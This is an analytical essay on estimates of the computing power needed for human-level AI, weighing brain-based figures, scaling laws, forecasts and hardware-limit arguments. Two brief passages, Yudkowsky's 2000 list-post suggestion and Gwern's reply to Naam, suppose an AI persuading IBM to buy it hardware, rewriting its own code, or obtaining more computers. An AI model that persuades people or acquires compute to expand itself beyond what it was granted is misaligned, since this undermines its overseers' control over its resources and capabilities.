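Zanichelli and colleagues call the level of detail needed to simulate a brain "a central, unresolved question". Nobody knows how important many features of the brain are, including glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), particular proteins, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Large clusters of GPUs have come close to simulating networks the size of a human brain, but only with simplified neurons, so the speed of these simulations doesn't show what a faithful copy would need. They recommend first collecting complete data on worms, flies and young zebrafish to learn which details can be left out.

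### Would a gaming card be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that the requirement is probably at or below the low end of Carlsmith's range. He prefers an estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, which gives at most 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second, and he allows one operation for each. He calls the resulting 10¹⁴ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". The Nvidia RTX 4090, the best gaming graphics card in January 2023, when he wrote, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He was 75% confident that a PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He was referring to a mature AI, about three years after researchers had learned how to build one.

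Byrnes considers the bound conservative because someone who understood how the brain learns wouldn't simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes far longer. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate it perfectly, but in the 1990s rougher imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, which were about 120 times slower. For the brain, Byrnes guesses that a direct program would save a factor of about 100, and he says he gives no justification for the number. The rough console imitations needed patches for particular games, so their programmers had to find out which inaccuracies mattered in each game.

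Byrnes at first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He reasoned partly that a tenth of the cortex seems to hold roughly the kind of knowledge that a language model holds, in about 10¹⁰ bits. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card could read that much only ten times a second, and its 24 gigabytes of memory would hold about a quarter of it.

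Byrnes stood by his conclusion. People often need a reminder before they recall something, which suggests to him that most memories are dormant at any moment. If he is right, a program might not have to read every memory for each thought, and the PC could keep most of them in slower memory. How often it would have to fetch them depends on how the program works, and nobody has written it yet.

A commenter objected that the card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are tables with few zeros. Even within a small patch of cortex, at most about one in ten possible connections exists, the same proportion as in Mahoney's cubes. At that density, storing 10¹⁴ synapses as dense matrices would take 10¹⁵ entries, and updating them all 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 1,200 cards.

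The commenter added that bandwidth would limit the card in any case. A card simulating a single brain, like one running a language model for a single user, can seldom reuse a number it has read from memory. At one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 100 times the card's bandwidth. One hundred cards would supply that, but they have only 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, and storing the network at one byte per synapse would take about 4,200 cards.

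In the comments, an engineer who designs AI hardware did a similar calculation for Nvidia's data-centre chips. He assumed 68 billion neurons (the usual count is 86 billion) with 1,000 connections each, all updated 1,000 times a second. On those assumptions, 17 H100s would be fast enough, but storing the connections would take about 960, costing $24 million.

Byrnes answered that a program needn't store a number for every synapse. Ten neighbouring synapses might act as a single connection, and a programmer might replace a column of 100 neurons with one unit of code. He also compared the cortex with GPT-3. One pass through GPT-3 and back takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. By his figures, the tenth of the cortex that does comparable work uses 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. So he doubts that the brain's large number of synapses is a way to save computing. But the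 comparison works only if one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as a human thought, which his critic would deny.

The commenters' calculations show that one card can't run a network with the brain's connections at full speed. They don't refute Byrnes's prediction that someone will find a much more compact program. That prediction depends on his view of how the cortex learns, as he acknowledges. He writes that the most likely way for him to be badly wrong is that researchers never discover some principle the brain uses to save computing, and make up for it with far larger machines.

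### How much theory does each figure need?

| Estimate | FLOP/s | What has to be true for it to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | Nothing smaller than a molecule matters |
| Spiking neurons or metabolism | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | The chemistry left out doesn't affect thinking |
| Carlsmith's main range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Fairly simple formulas capture what synapses and neurons contribute |
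| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Efficient programs can replace groups of neurons everywhere, as in the retina |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ or less | The cortex uses methods that programmers can find and write more compactly |

The assumptions further down the table require more knowledge of how the brain works. The assumption about molecules is ordinary science. Choosing between spiking neurons and metabolism requires a theory of the brain, but not necessarily a theory of intelligence. For example, experimenters could discover that glial cells make no difference to behaviour without learning why that behaviour is intelligent.

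Moravec and Byrnes have to know more because they replace the brain's mechanisms with different ones. They need to know what the original mechanisms achieve and that the replacements achieve it too. For the whole brain, that knowledge is most of a theory of intelligence. Byrnes can cite the count of synaptic operations to support his speed figure, but his memory figure depends on the program being as compact as he expects.

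The argument from existence avoids a theory of intelligence, but only by accepting a very large figure or relying on experiments that nobody has finished. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is in between and is, as he says, an informed bet about which simplifications will turn out to be harmless.

### From a figure to a date

Many people want brain-based figures to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky (2021) attacked this use in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, through an imaginary 1988 conversation with Moravec. The imagined Moravec estimates that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, projects that supercomputers will reach that speed by about 2010, and concludes that strong AI will arrive around then.

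In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the real Moravec described his forecasts differently. He wrote that in the mid-1980s he had given up on an AI supercomputer and predicted that a $10,000 machine would have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030. Yudkowsky also says in a footnote that supercomputers reached 10¹³ in 2008, but Moravec wrote in 2004 that several had already passed it. Neither point affects the main criticism.

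Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power, but nobody could plot knowledge about building minds with any precision, and people knew almost nothing about how much computing power a mind would take at a given level of knowledge.

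Yudkowsky argues that the brain's figure can't replace a theory of intelligence, because brains and computers work so differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever the brain does in a moment of perception, it must do in 100 sequential steps or fewer. It makes up for this with billions of cells working in parallel. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel jobs one after another, but a thousand slow processors often can't speed up a job whose steps must happen in order. The brain may therefore use an enormous number of operations for something a chip could do with a few. Synapses are also imprecise, so exact arithmetic takes more synapses than transistors. Yudkowsky concludes that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind that runs on fewer operations per second than the brain puts to use.

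If he is right, the brain's figure is still a generous upper bound, but it doesn't mark when AI becomes possible. A designer who understood minds well could succeed long before computers reached 10¹³ operations a second, while one who understood them badly might need far more.

The Moravec whom Yudkowsky imagines replies that computers improve so quickly that even if two of his figures were each wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only about seven years. That is a good answer to errors in counting neurons. But if the first designs needed a million times as much computing as the brain, and speed doubled every year, AI would arrive 20 years late, and Moravec had no way to rule that out.

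The argument resumed over a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who combined brain-based figures with estimates of the cost of training. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Some of her defenders said that such figures were meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Others pointed out that every forecast of AI needs some estimate of the computing required, and that rejecting the brain-based figure doesn't supply a better one. Yudkowsky could accept that, since he thinks the timing is nearly impossible to forecast. A later essay on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions held up but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

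### The missing program

An upper bound on the hardware needed for human-level AI can limit its arrival date only if someone can also produce the program. Turing saw this problem in 1950. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that filling 10⁹ bits would take about sixty people fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He preferred to build a simpler machine that could learn like a child.

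John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser in the early 1970s, thought that the computers of the time were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought that computers needed to be about a million times faster. An estimate of the brain's computing power could not have settled their disagreement, because even if it showed that 10¹² operations a second are enough, 10⁶ might also be enough.

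Copying a brain would avoid having to design a program, but researchers would have to measure the brain first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron and its connections cost $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Such a map shows where the connections are but usually reveals little about the molecules that determine how strong they are. Researchers would have to infer the strengths from recordings of the brain at work, and no method has yet recorded every spike of most of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

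If a copy of the brain worked, it would prove without any theory that its hardware was enough. It could also lower the figure. Larson suggested to Carlsmith that once someone has successfully simulated even a simple nervous system, researchers will know how much detail is sufficient and can then simplify the simulation.

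## Can a machine be shown too weak for every design?

In September 2001 Leitl told the Extropians list that nobody could implement AI on current hardware. He said such an AI would be too slow, like a mind run on a Turing machine (the simplest kind of general-purpose computer) made of paper tape and trained termites.

Taken literally, Leitl's statement is claim C, that no human-level design runs on the machine at the required speed. It covers every program that anyone could write for a computer of 2001, whereas Porter and Mahoney had each rejected one way of running one network. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible one-kilobyte programs alone, so nobody can check them one at a time. Proving the claim requires identifying something that every human-level program must do and showing that the machine can't do it, as with the pixel count for video decoders.

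Computer scientists struggle to prove that a machine is too weak for every design even when the task is exactly defined, and human-level work has no exact definition. Most believe that the work needed to solve certain routing and scheduling puzzles grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, but nobody has proved that a circuit solving them needs more than a few logic gates per bit of input.

### Leitl's grounds

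Leitl was answering Charles Hixson, who felt fairly sure that hardware wouldn't be the problem once the software was ready. Hixson had seen a plug-in board with a 2 GHz processor and a 25-gigabyte disk for about $700. Four of these in a tower computer would cost about $5,000, and five towers would make a "good starter system" of 25 processors. He thought five such groups, or 125 processors, might be enough for an AI.

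Most of Leitl's objections were about memory and connections. Boards in one tower share a single data path, so they slow one another down. He was certain that an AI would be short of memory bandwidth, and he thought its work would divide easily among many cheap processors with good links. He had a million in mind, but ordinary clusters could grow to only a few thousand machines before space, power, cooling and breakdowns became serious problems.

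None of this establishes how much computing an AI needs. For that, Leitl relied on the brain, which he called a "natural nanocomputer". He said a program wouldn't have to follow single molecules, but would have to account for every process that matters to thought. Hixson suggested that human thinking might be inefficient. Leitl replied that past estimates had been so bad that one should assume the brain is about as efficient as anything can be, or even more so. He gave no figure and said he no longer shared Hixson's fondness for numbers.

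If each of Hixson's 125 processors did one floating-point operation per clock cycle, the cluster would reach 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is 40 times below the bottom of Carlsmith's main range for the brain. But Byrnes guesses that a direct program could manage with a hundredth of his estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The cluster would run such a program at a quarter of human speed, just above the 20% he asks for. Memory bandwidth doesn't clearly rule out the cluster either. A PC of the time could read roughly a gigabyte a second, so 125 of them could read the 10 gigabytes that Byrnes first allowed for an adult's knowledge about 12 times a second.

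Leitl would have rejected Byrnes's program because it doesn't reproduce what the brain does. He wrote about "naturally intelligent" systems and said that if he wanted symbolic logic he could get Mathematica. He was probably right that no 2001 machine could run a close imitation of a brain. To extend that conclusion to all AI, he had to assume that only a close imitation of a brain would be intelligent, and he gave no argument for that.

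### Too slow or too small?

With enough tape and time, Leitl's termites could run any program. Mike Linksvayer had raised this point on the same list in April 2000, in response to the view that computers had too little storage and power for AI. He could understand the limit on storage, but he asked why an intelligent program on very slow hardware couldn't be very slow.

This question led Brown to call a mind running a million times too slowly useless, and Yudkowsky to disagree. Yudkowsky suggested that, besides rewriting its own code, such a mind could leave most of its work to automatic processes and add an occasional conscious thought. It could also persuade IBM to buy it more hardware. Or its makers could put the seed of a more powerful AI on a CD and give it to Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, to run on the first nanocomputer.

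Several of these suggestions depend on hardware getting faster. A mind that was useless to Brown in 2000 would reach human speed in 2020 if computers doubled in speed every year, or in 2040 if each doubling took two years. Leitl doubted that computers would keep improving that quickly. In the 2001 thread he pointed out that Moore's law describes how densely engineers can pack components on a chip, not performance, and that memory bandwidth was lagging.

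A proof that a machine has too little storage would be more useful than a proof that it is too slow, because it would hold at any speed and so would satisfy both Brown and Yudkowsky. But people can easily add storage. A Commodore 64 has 64 kilobytes, about 2,000 times less than the 10⁹ bits that Landauer estimated for human long-term memory. About 735 floppy disks of 170 kilobytes each would hold that much, and someone could swap them as the program needed them. The machine would then have enough storage but be extremely slow. So a proof about storage has to count everything the machine can reach, including disks, and a proof about speed has to include the time it takes to reach them.

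### How much must any mind store?

Storage is the one resource for which a simple proof covers every design. Suppose a system must be able to learn the answers to N unrelated yes-or-no questions, whatever those answers are. There are 2ᴺ possible sets of answers. Whatever program it runs, a machine with fewer than N bits of storage has fewer than 2ᴺ possible states, so at least two sets of answers must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same responses in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

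The proof doesn't give a value for N. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist, estimated in the 1980s how quickly people take in information that they later remember, for example from reading or looking at pictures. His estimate was around two bits a second, or something like 10⁹ bits over a lifetime. One of Hixson's 25-gigabyte disks could hold 200 times that lifetime total. Mahoney's estimate, made by counting synapses, was 10¹⁵ bits, which is 40 times what all 125 disks could hold together.

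The larger figure comes from assuming that a mind stores one independent bit in every synapse, so it applies to a particular way of storing knowledge. It is not a minimum for a program that needs one number where the brain uses ten synapses. Landauer's figure does not depend on this assumption because he measured what people remember rather than how their brains store it.

However, Landauer's figure describes what people remember, and a human-level AI has to remember only what its work requires. An accountant could forget her childhood and still do accounts. People also look things up without being thought less intelligent. A human-level system doesn't need an exceptional memory either, since most people don't have one. If Kim Peek really memorised 9,000 books, and each has 500,000 characters with about one bit of information per character (a rough figure for English), the books alone come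 to 4.5 × 10⁹ bits, which is more than Landauer's figure.

Even a proven minimum of 10⁹ bits would rule out a Commodore 64 without its disks, but very little hardware that anyone would now consider using.

The counting argument has more force in the case Mahoney was discussing, copying one person's brain. Luke had proposed recording a million neurons and training a network to behave the same way, and guessed that an hour of recording might be enough. At 10 bits a second from each neuron, an hour gives 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is 36 times Landauer's figure but only 1/28,000 of the synapse count. If the brain's behaviour really depends on 10¹⁵ independent bits, no training method can recover them from that recording. But a human-level AI doesn't have to copy anyone, so this isn't a limit on AI in general.

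### Is human-like AI intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that nobody can make human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They assume very good conditions for an imaginary engineer, who can draw examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with a suitable response. She must find a program, no longer than a set length, that responds suitably somewhat more often than random choice would. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, the theorem states that no efficient method can do this for every possible source of examples, where "efficient" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof shows that such a method would also solve a problem already known to be hard.

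Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the theorem rests on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The theorem covers every possible source, including ones whose patterns are as well hidden as those in a coded message. Human behaviour is a single source, and it may have structure that makes it much easier to learn. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and accounting for how each learning system finds some patterns more easily than others.

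Guerzhoy's objection seems right to us. A method that fails on some sources can still succeed on the one that matters, and a designer can choose it for that reason. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every design for the task people care about.

Even a repaired theorem would not establish claim C. The theorem is about finding a program by learning, so it would leave open whether a human-level program exists that could run on a laptop. It also gives no figure for how much computation is needed, because "intractable" describes how fast the work grows as problems get larger. A particular machine might still be able to solve problems of the size that people need.

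The essayist Gwern Branwen argues more generally in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results about complexity usually concern methods that must always find the exact best answer for any possible input, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, so a programmer who planned to check them all would conclude that no computer could solve the problem. Yet people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

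Gwern lists other ways round such results. Quicksort, a common way of sorting data, is slower than merge sort in the worst case but usually faster in practice. A program that sorts only numbers can beat the theoretical limit for one that must sort anything. Complexity theory also ignores, by design, fixed differences in speed between programs, but careful programming and specialised chips can make a program many times faster, which can decide the result of a resource check. *10 quick takes about AGI* also says the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly describe how fully general methods perform as problems grow without limit.

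Gwern's main target is an argument by Ramez Naam against runaway self-improvement. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then handle twice the difficulty, so it could design a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as they are, or only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam assumed both the square relationship and a fixed amount of computing. Gwern points out the second assumption, and an AI might be able to get more computers.

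Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that such limits on computation might plausibly apply to brains just as well as to computers. This is a further problem for deriving claim C from complexity theory. If a result showed that no physical system of modest size could do some task, people couldn't do it either, so the task would not be part of human-level work. To rule out a machine but not the brain, a proof has to identify something the brain has and the machine lacks, such as more memory or more operations per second. We would then again have to count what the brain uses and ask how much of it is necessary.

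### A line that ends at 10²⁶ parameters

Another approach is to measure existing systems and extend the trend. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025), Zhan, Zhao and colleagues projected that a language model would need 10²⁶ parameters to reach what they call the Autonomous Level.

The test counts how many wrong answers a system gives before it finds the right one. A system is at the Autonomous Level if both the average and the variance of this count are finite, and at the Limited Level if both are infinite. For example, suppose the chance of exactly x failures falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ. The average is finite only if a is greater than 2, and the variance only if a is greater than 3. At lower values of a, tasks that take an enormous number of attempts are rare, but not rare enough to keep the average or variance finite.

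Simple systems that recognise handwritten digits passed this test. Most systems for vision, search, recommendation and language were at the Limited Level. Scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, and the researchers extended that line until it reached the Autonomous Level.

The resulting parameter count is 10⁵ times the number of neurons in all human brains combined. Zhan and colleagues calculate that loading such a model would take 5 × 10¹⁵ H100s, worth 40 million times Apple's market value, and that hardware would need 70 years of Moore's law to catch up. The chip count is right if each parameter takes four bytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

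The researchers say they assume the straight line continues. If today's largest models have about 10¹² parameters, it has to continue for another 14 powers of ten. A line twice as steep from the same starting point would need only seven, giving an answer of 10¹⁹ parameters, ten million times fewer. A better architecture could make the line steeper or raise it.

The paper attributes the size of the 10²⁶ figure to current methods, which it describes as superficial imitation without a grasp of how tasks work. If that is correct, the estimate applies only to one family of designs, and a system that did grasp the tasks could be far smaller. The brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses, so if a synapse is roughly comparable to a parameter, the estimate is a hundred billion times what a person uses.

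The standard is also higher than human level. A system that solved 999 tasks out of 1,000 on the first try and never solved the last would have an infinite average number of failures. Most people would do worse on a list that included difficult mathematics, so it isn't clear that a person would reach the Autonomous Level.

### Multiplying ten guesses

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI for the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, give a forecast rather than a proof in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They count AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly all human jobs, including physical ones, for less than $25 an hour, and companies have already deployed it widely. They multiply their estimates for ten steps, from finding the algorithms (60%) to avoiding a severe depression (95%), and get 0.4%.

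The least likely step, at 16%, is that running the AI becomes cheap enough. The two men start from the brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They are very uncertain how much computation an AI would need, and give an 80% chance that it is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's figure, in either direction. They also think that matching the brain's computation costs about 100,000 times too much, and that hardware will improve by no more than a factor of 100.

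A design that needed as much computing as the brain would therefore still cost 1,000 times too much. An affordable design could use at most a thousandth of their figure for the brain, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If we draw their uncertainty as a bell curve over powers of ten, about 17% of it lies below that point, close to their 16%.

This step depends almost entirely on where the curve is centred. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. Centring the curve there, with the same spread and hardware costs, raises the chance from 16% to nearly 80%, and the final result from 0.4% to about 2%. The final result would rise further if we also raised Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 46% estimate for making enough chips and electricity. That estimate also depends on how much computing the AI needs, since they think it might take anything from 100,000 silicon wafers to a billion.

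So the forecast still holds after this change, mainly because nine other steps remain, but it gives little support to claim C. The two men don't assume any particular algorithm, and they allow that someone might build a very intelligent but expensive system before 2043. However, they do assume that the requirements of unknown designs cluster around the brain's. A wide spread is a reasonable way to express ignorance about those designs, but it doesn't add support for centring the estimate on the brain.

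### Is hardware nearly finished improving?

Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that people discuss AGI as an abstract idea and forget that computers have to move data through space. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient, but moving data doesn't improve nearly as much. A processor's larger caches use the same technology as its smallest one but are slower because they are farther from the cores. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

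In his view, graphics processors reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and calculations on numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. He expected improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. Since each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more computing, he expected scaling to last only one or two more years.

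Dettmers accepts that today's systems are useful. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that an AI model had written over 95% of the essay itself from his dictation. His definition of AGI includes physical work, which he thinks will be hard for robots to learn because data from the physical world is expensive. That argument doesn't apply to intellectual work.

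The important step for claim C is his statement that the transformer is "close to physically optimal". He means that it combines nearby and distant information about as efficiently as hardware allows. Even if he is right, a program can make excellent use of a chip and still do far more work than its task requires. For example, a program that checks every route in the travelling salesman problem could use nearly all of a data centre's computing capacity, even though other methods find the shortest route in far fewer steps.

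Dettmers replies that ideas within a field are so closely related that new ones bring only small refinements, and he expects little from state-space models, an alternative way of handling long texts. This is a prediction about what researchers will discover, and no law of physics implies it. Estimates of past algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so it doesn't seem to have been negligible, although better data accounts for part of the gains. State-space methods are already appearing in real systems, according to the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), on which Dettmers debated his critic Dan Fu.

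The limit that Dettmers describes is also not set by physics itself. The brain does a person's intellectual work on about 20 watts. An H100 can draw 700 watts, which at the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit would be enough to erase more than 200 million bits for every floating-point operation the chip performs. Engineers may never get close to that minimum, but the obstacle would then be the cost and difficulty of making better chips, which could change with a different technology.

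Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, thinks present chips could do much more than they do now. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his reply, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. He also points out that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect what the newest clusters can do.

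If software could use all of the hardware's capacity, training would be up to five times as fast. The possible gain for running a model is harder to judge, because much of the arithmetic capacity is idle while data is read from memory. The H100 that ran Qwen-2.5-7B would have been about 3.8 times as fast if it had read its memory at full speed, but it would still have left most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

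A fourfold or fivefold gain matters if human-level AI needs slightly more than present machines supply, but hardly matters if it needs a million times more. Neither man's figures show which is true. To rule out every human-level design because of hardware limits, Dettmers would need to know the minimum that any such design requires. Fu would need one design that works to show that the spare capacity he cites makes the hardware sufficient.

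## What do trained networks show, whose workings are not understood?

Large neural networks already work to some degree, and engineers know their architecture. Engineers can calculate from the published parameters of Mistral Large 4 how much computation each token takes, but nobody can work out from them whether the model can draft a sound contract, so people find out by asking it to draft one.

During training, a computer gives the network a passage of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the network contains mechanisms that nobody designed and that researchers mostly can't explain. Loosemore thought it impossible to deduce such mechanisms from what they have to achieve, and he feared that searching for them might take a computer the size of a planet. Training is such a search, and developers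 can now measure how much computing it takes, at least for the abilities that networks have reached so far.

### Predicting the error of a larger network

A scaling law is a measured relation between the size of a training run and the error of the resulting network. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks to find the constants in the error formula that others later used to estimate algorithmic progress:

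L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is again the average error per token, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, here in tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula for L gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

An error of L means that the network typically gives the actual next token a probability of e^−L.

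| Network | Training computation | Error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.94 | 14% |
| Ten times the parameters and text | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.81 | 16% |
| Unlimited parameters and text | Unlimited | 1.69 | 18% |

More computing and data have "consistently led to better performance", according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Developers can use formulas to estimate a network's error before training it. Even a perfect predictor would have some error, because people could have continued most sentences in several ways.

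The formula does not predict what a network with an error of 1.81 can do. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher with roughly the same amount of computing as Chinchilla, but with four times as many parameters and much less text. The formula puts their errors only 3% apart, but on a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla about 67.5%. The researchers learned this by giving both networks the exam.

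An average over tokens can also hide the mistakes that matter. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and depends on one minus sign. If a network gives that sign a probability of 1% instead of 90%, its proof will almost certainly fail, but its average error rises by only 0.0045. The table's hundredfold increase in computing lowers the error by 27 times that amount. A forecaster therefore needs a further assumption to get from prediction error to human-level work.

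### Cotra's report

In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra supposed that a human-level network would use about as much computation per second as a brain does, and then estimated the cost of training a network of that size. In simplified form:

training computation = FLOP per second of running × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A lesson is one attempt at a task, lasting long enough to produce feedback on how well the network did. That feedback might take a second for predicting a word and a year for a business plan. For example, if running the network takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and training takes 10¹³ lessons, one-second lessons need 10²⁸ FLOP in total and day-long lessons need almost 10³³. Cotra estimated the number of lessons from how much more data existing networks needed as they grew. She also tried quite different starting points, including all the computation that animals' brains have performed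 during evolution, and took a weighted average.

Cotra then projected when anyone could afford that much computing, and this part failed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander's review, relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox that covers both Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, who added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Both expected effective computing (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because the computing used in the largest training runs rose 3.6-fold and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient.

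Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would become cheaper. Their large mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of six image-recognition networks, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on an AI that could transform the economy, because nobody could yet optimise for that directly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

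Alexander says the forecast had to cover growth of about twelve powers of ten. That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Many people in the field now expect a similar date, but their agreement doesn't show that it is right.

Alexander considers Cotra's choice of anchors a success, or possibly good luck. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with lessons lasting hours to days, hardly changes the forecast date. But even if AGI arrives in 2030, that will be little evidence that Cotra estimated the required computing correctly, because growth of 10.7-fold a year would make up for a thousandfold underestimate in three years. An error that large matters much more when judging whether a particular machine is powerful enough.

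### Epoch's direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed using scaling laws, rather than facts about the brain, to bound the training computation needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up science and economic growth. They assumed that if nobody can tell a network's scientific papers from a scientist's, the network is as competent as the scientist at producing them.

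The method uses L minus 1.69, the part of the error that more training could remove. When an ideal judge reads human text, this is also the average evidence each token gives that the network didn't write it. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs 4.6 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 100. Chinchilla's removable error is about 0.25, so the judge needs about 19 tokens. If Chinchilla had been trained with 100 times as much computation, the judge would need 37.

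A scientific paper might be 10,000 tokens long. The removable error has to fall to 0.00046 to keep the judge below those odds for the whole paper. Extending DeepMind's formula that far gives a training computation of about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The method also allows for human judges noticing less than an ideal judge would. If a judge notices a tenth of the evidence, the network's removable error can be ten times as large, and the training computation falls by a factor of about 3 million, to 10³⁵ FLOP.

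The result therefore depends heavily on a guess about judges, and also on the scaling law. In 2024 Besiroglu and others refitted DeepMind's data and got different exponents and an unavoidable error of 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their numbers, the ideal judge's requirement falls by a factor of about 3,000, to about 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Both formulas describe the networks that DeepMind trained reasonably well, but they give very different results when extended by 14 or more powers of ten.

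Barnett also thought AI could transform the economy before reaching this standard. He centred his own estimate on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three powers of ten. Epoch AI warned that the model's outputs were not its authors' overall view of when such AI would arrive. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* uses the same reasoning to support a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

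That date is still far off, so nobody can say yet whether the forecast was good. The framework's more modest claim, that general measures of AI performance are fairly predictable over short periods, has done well so far. Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held. But since 2024 developers have also greatly improved models by training them to reason step by step and letting them reason for longer. L measures how well a network imitates text, so it doesn't reflect either improvement. A network could learn to do a scientist's work even if its writing were still easy to distinguish from a scientist's.

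### What the closed models run on

Today's leading models almost certainly took far less than 10³⁵ FLOP to train. Their makers don't disclose the amount, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the parameter counts of their best models secret. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, so the model can run in ordinary commercial data centres.

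A company's spending puts a rough upper limit on the computation it can use for training. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $10 billion pays for 5 billion hours, or 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at peak speed. Newer chips may do a few times more computation for the same money. But much of the spending goes on serving customers and running experiments, and no chip runs at peak speed for months. Even if all 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP went into training, 10³⁵ FLOP would be more than 5 million times as much.

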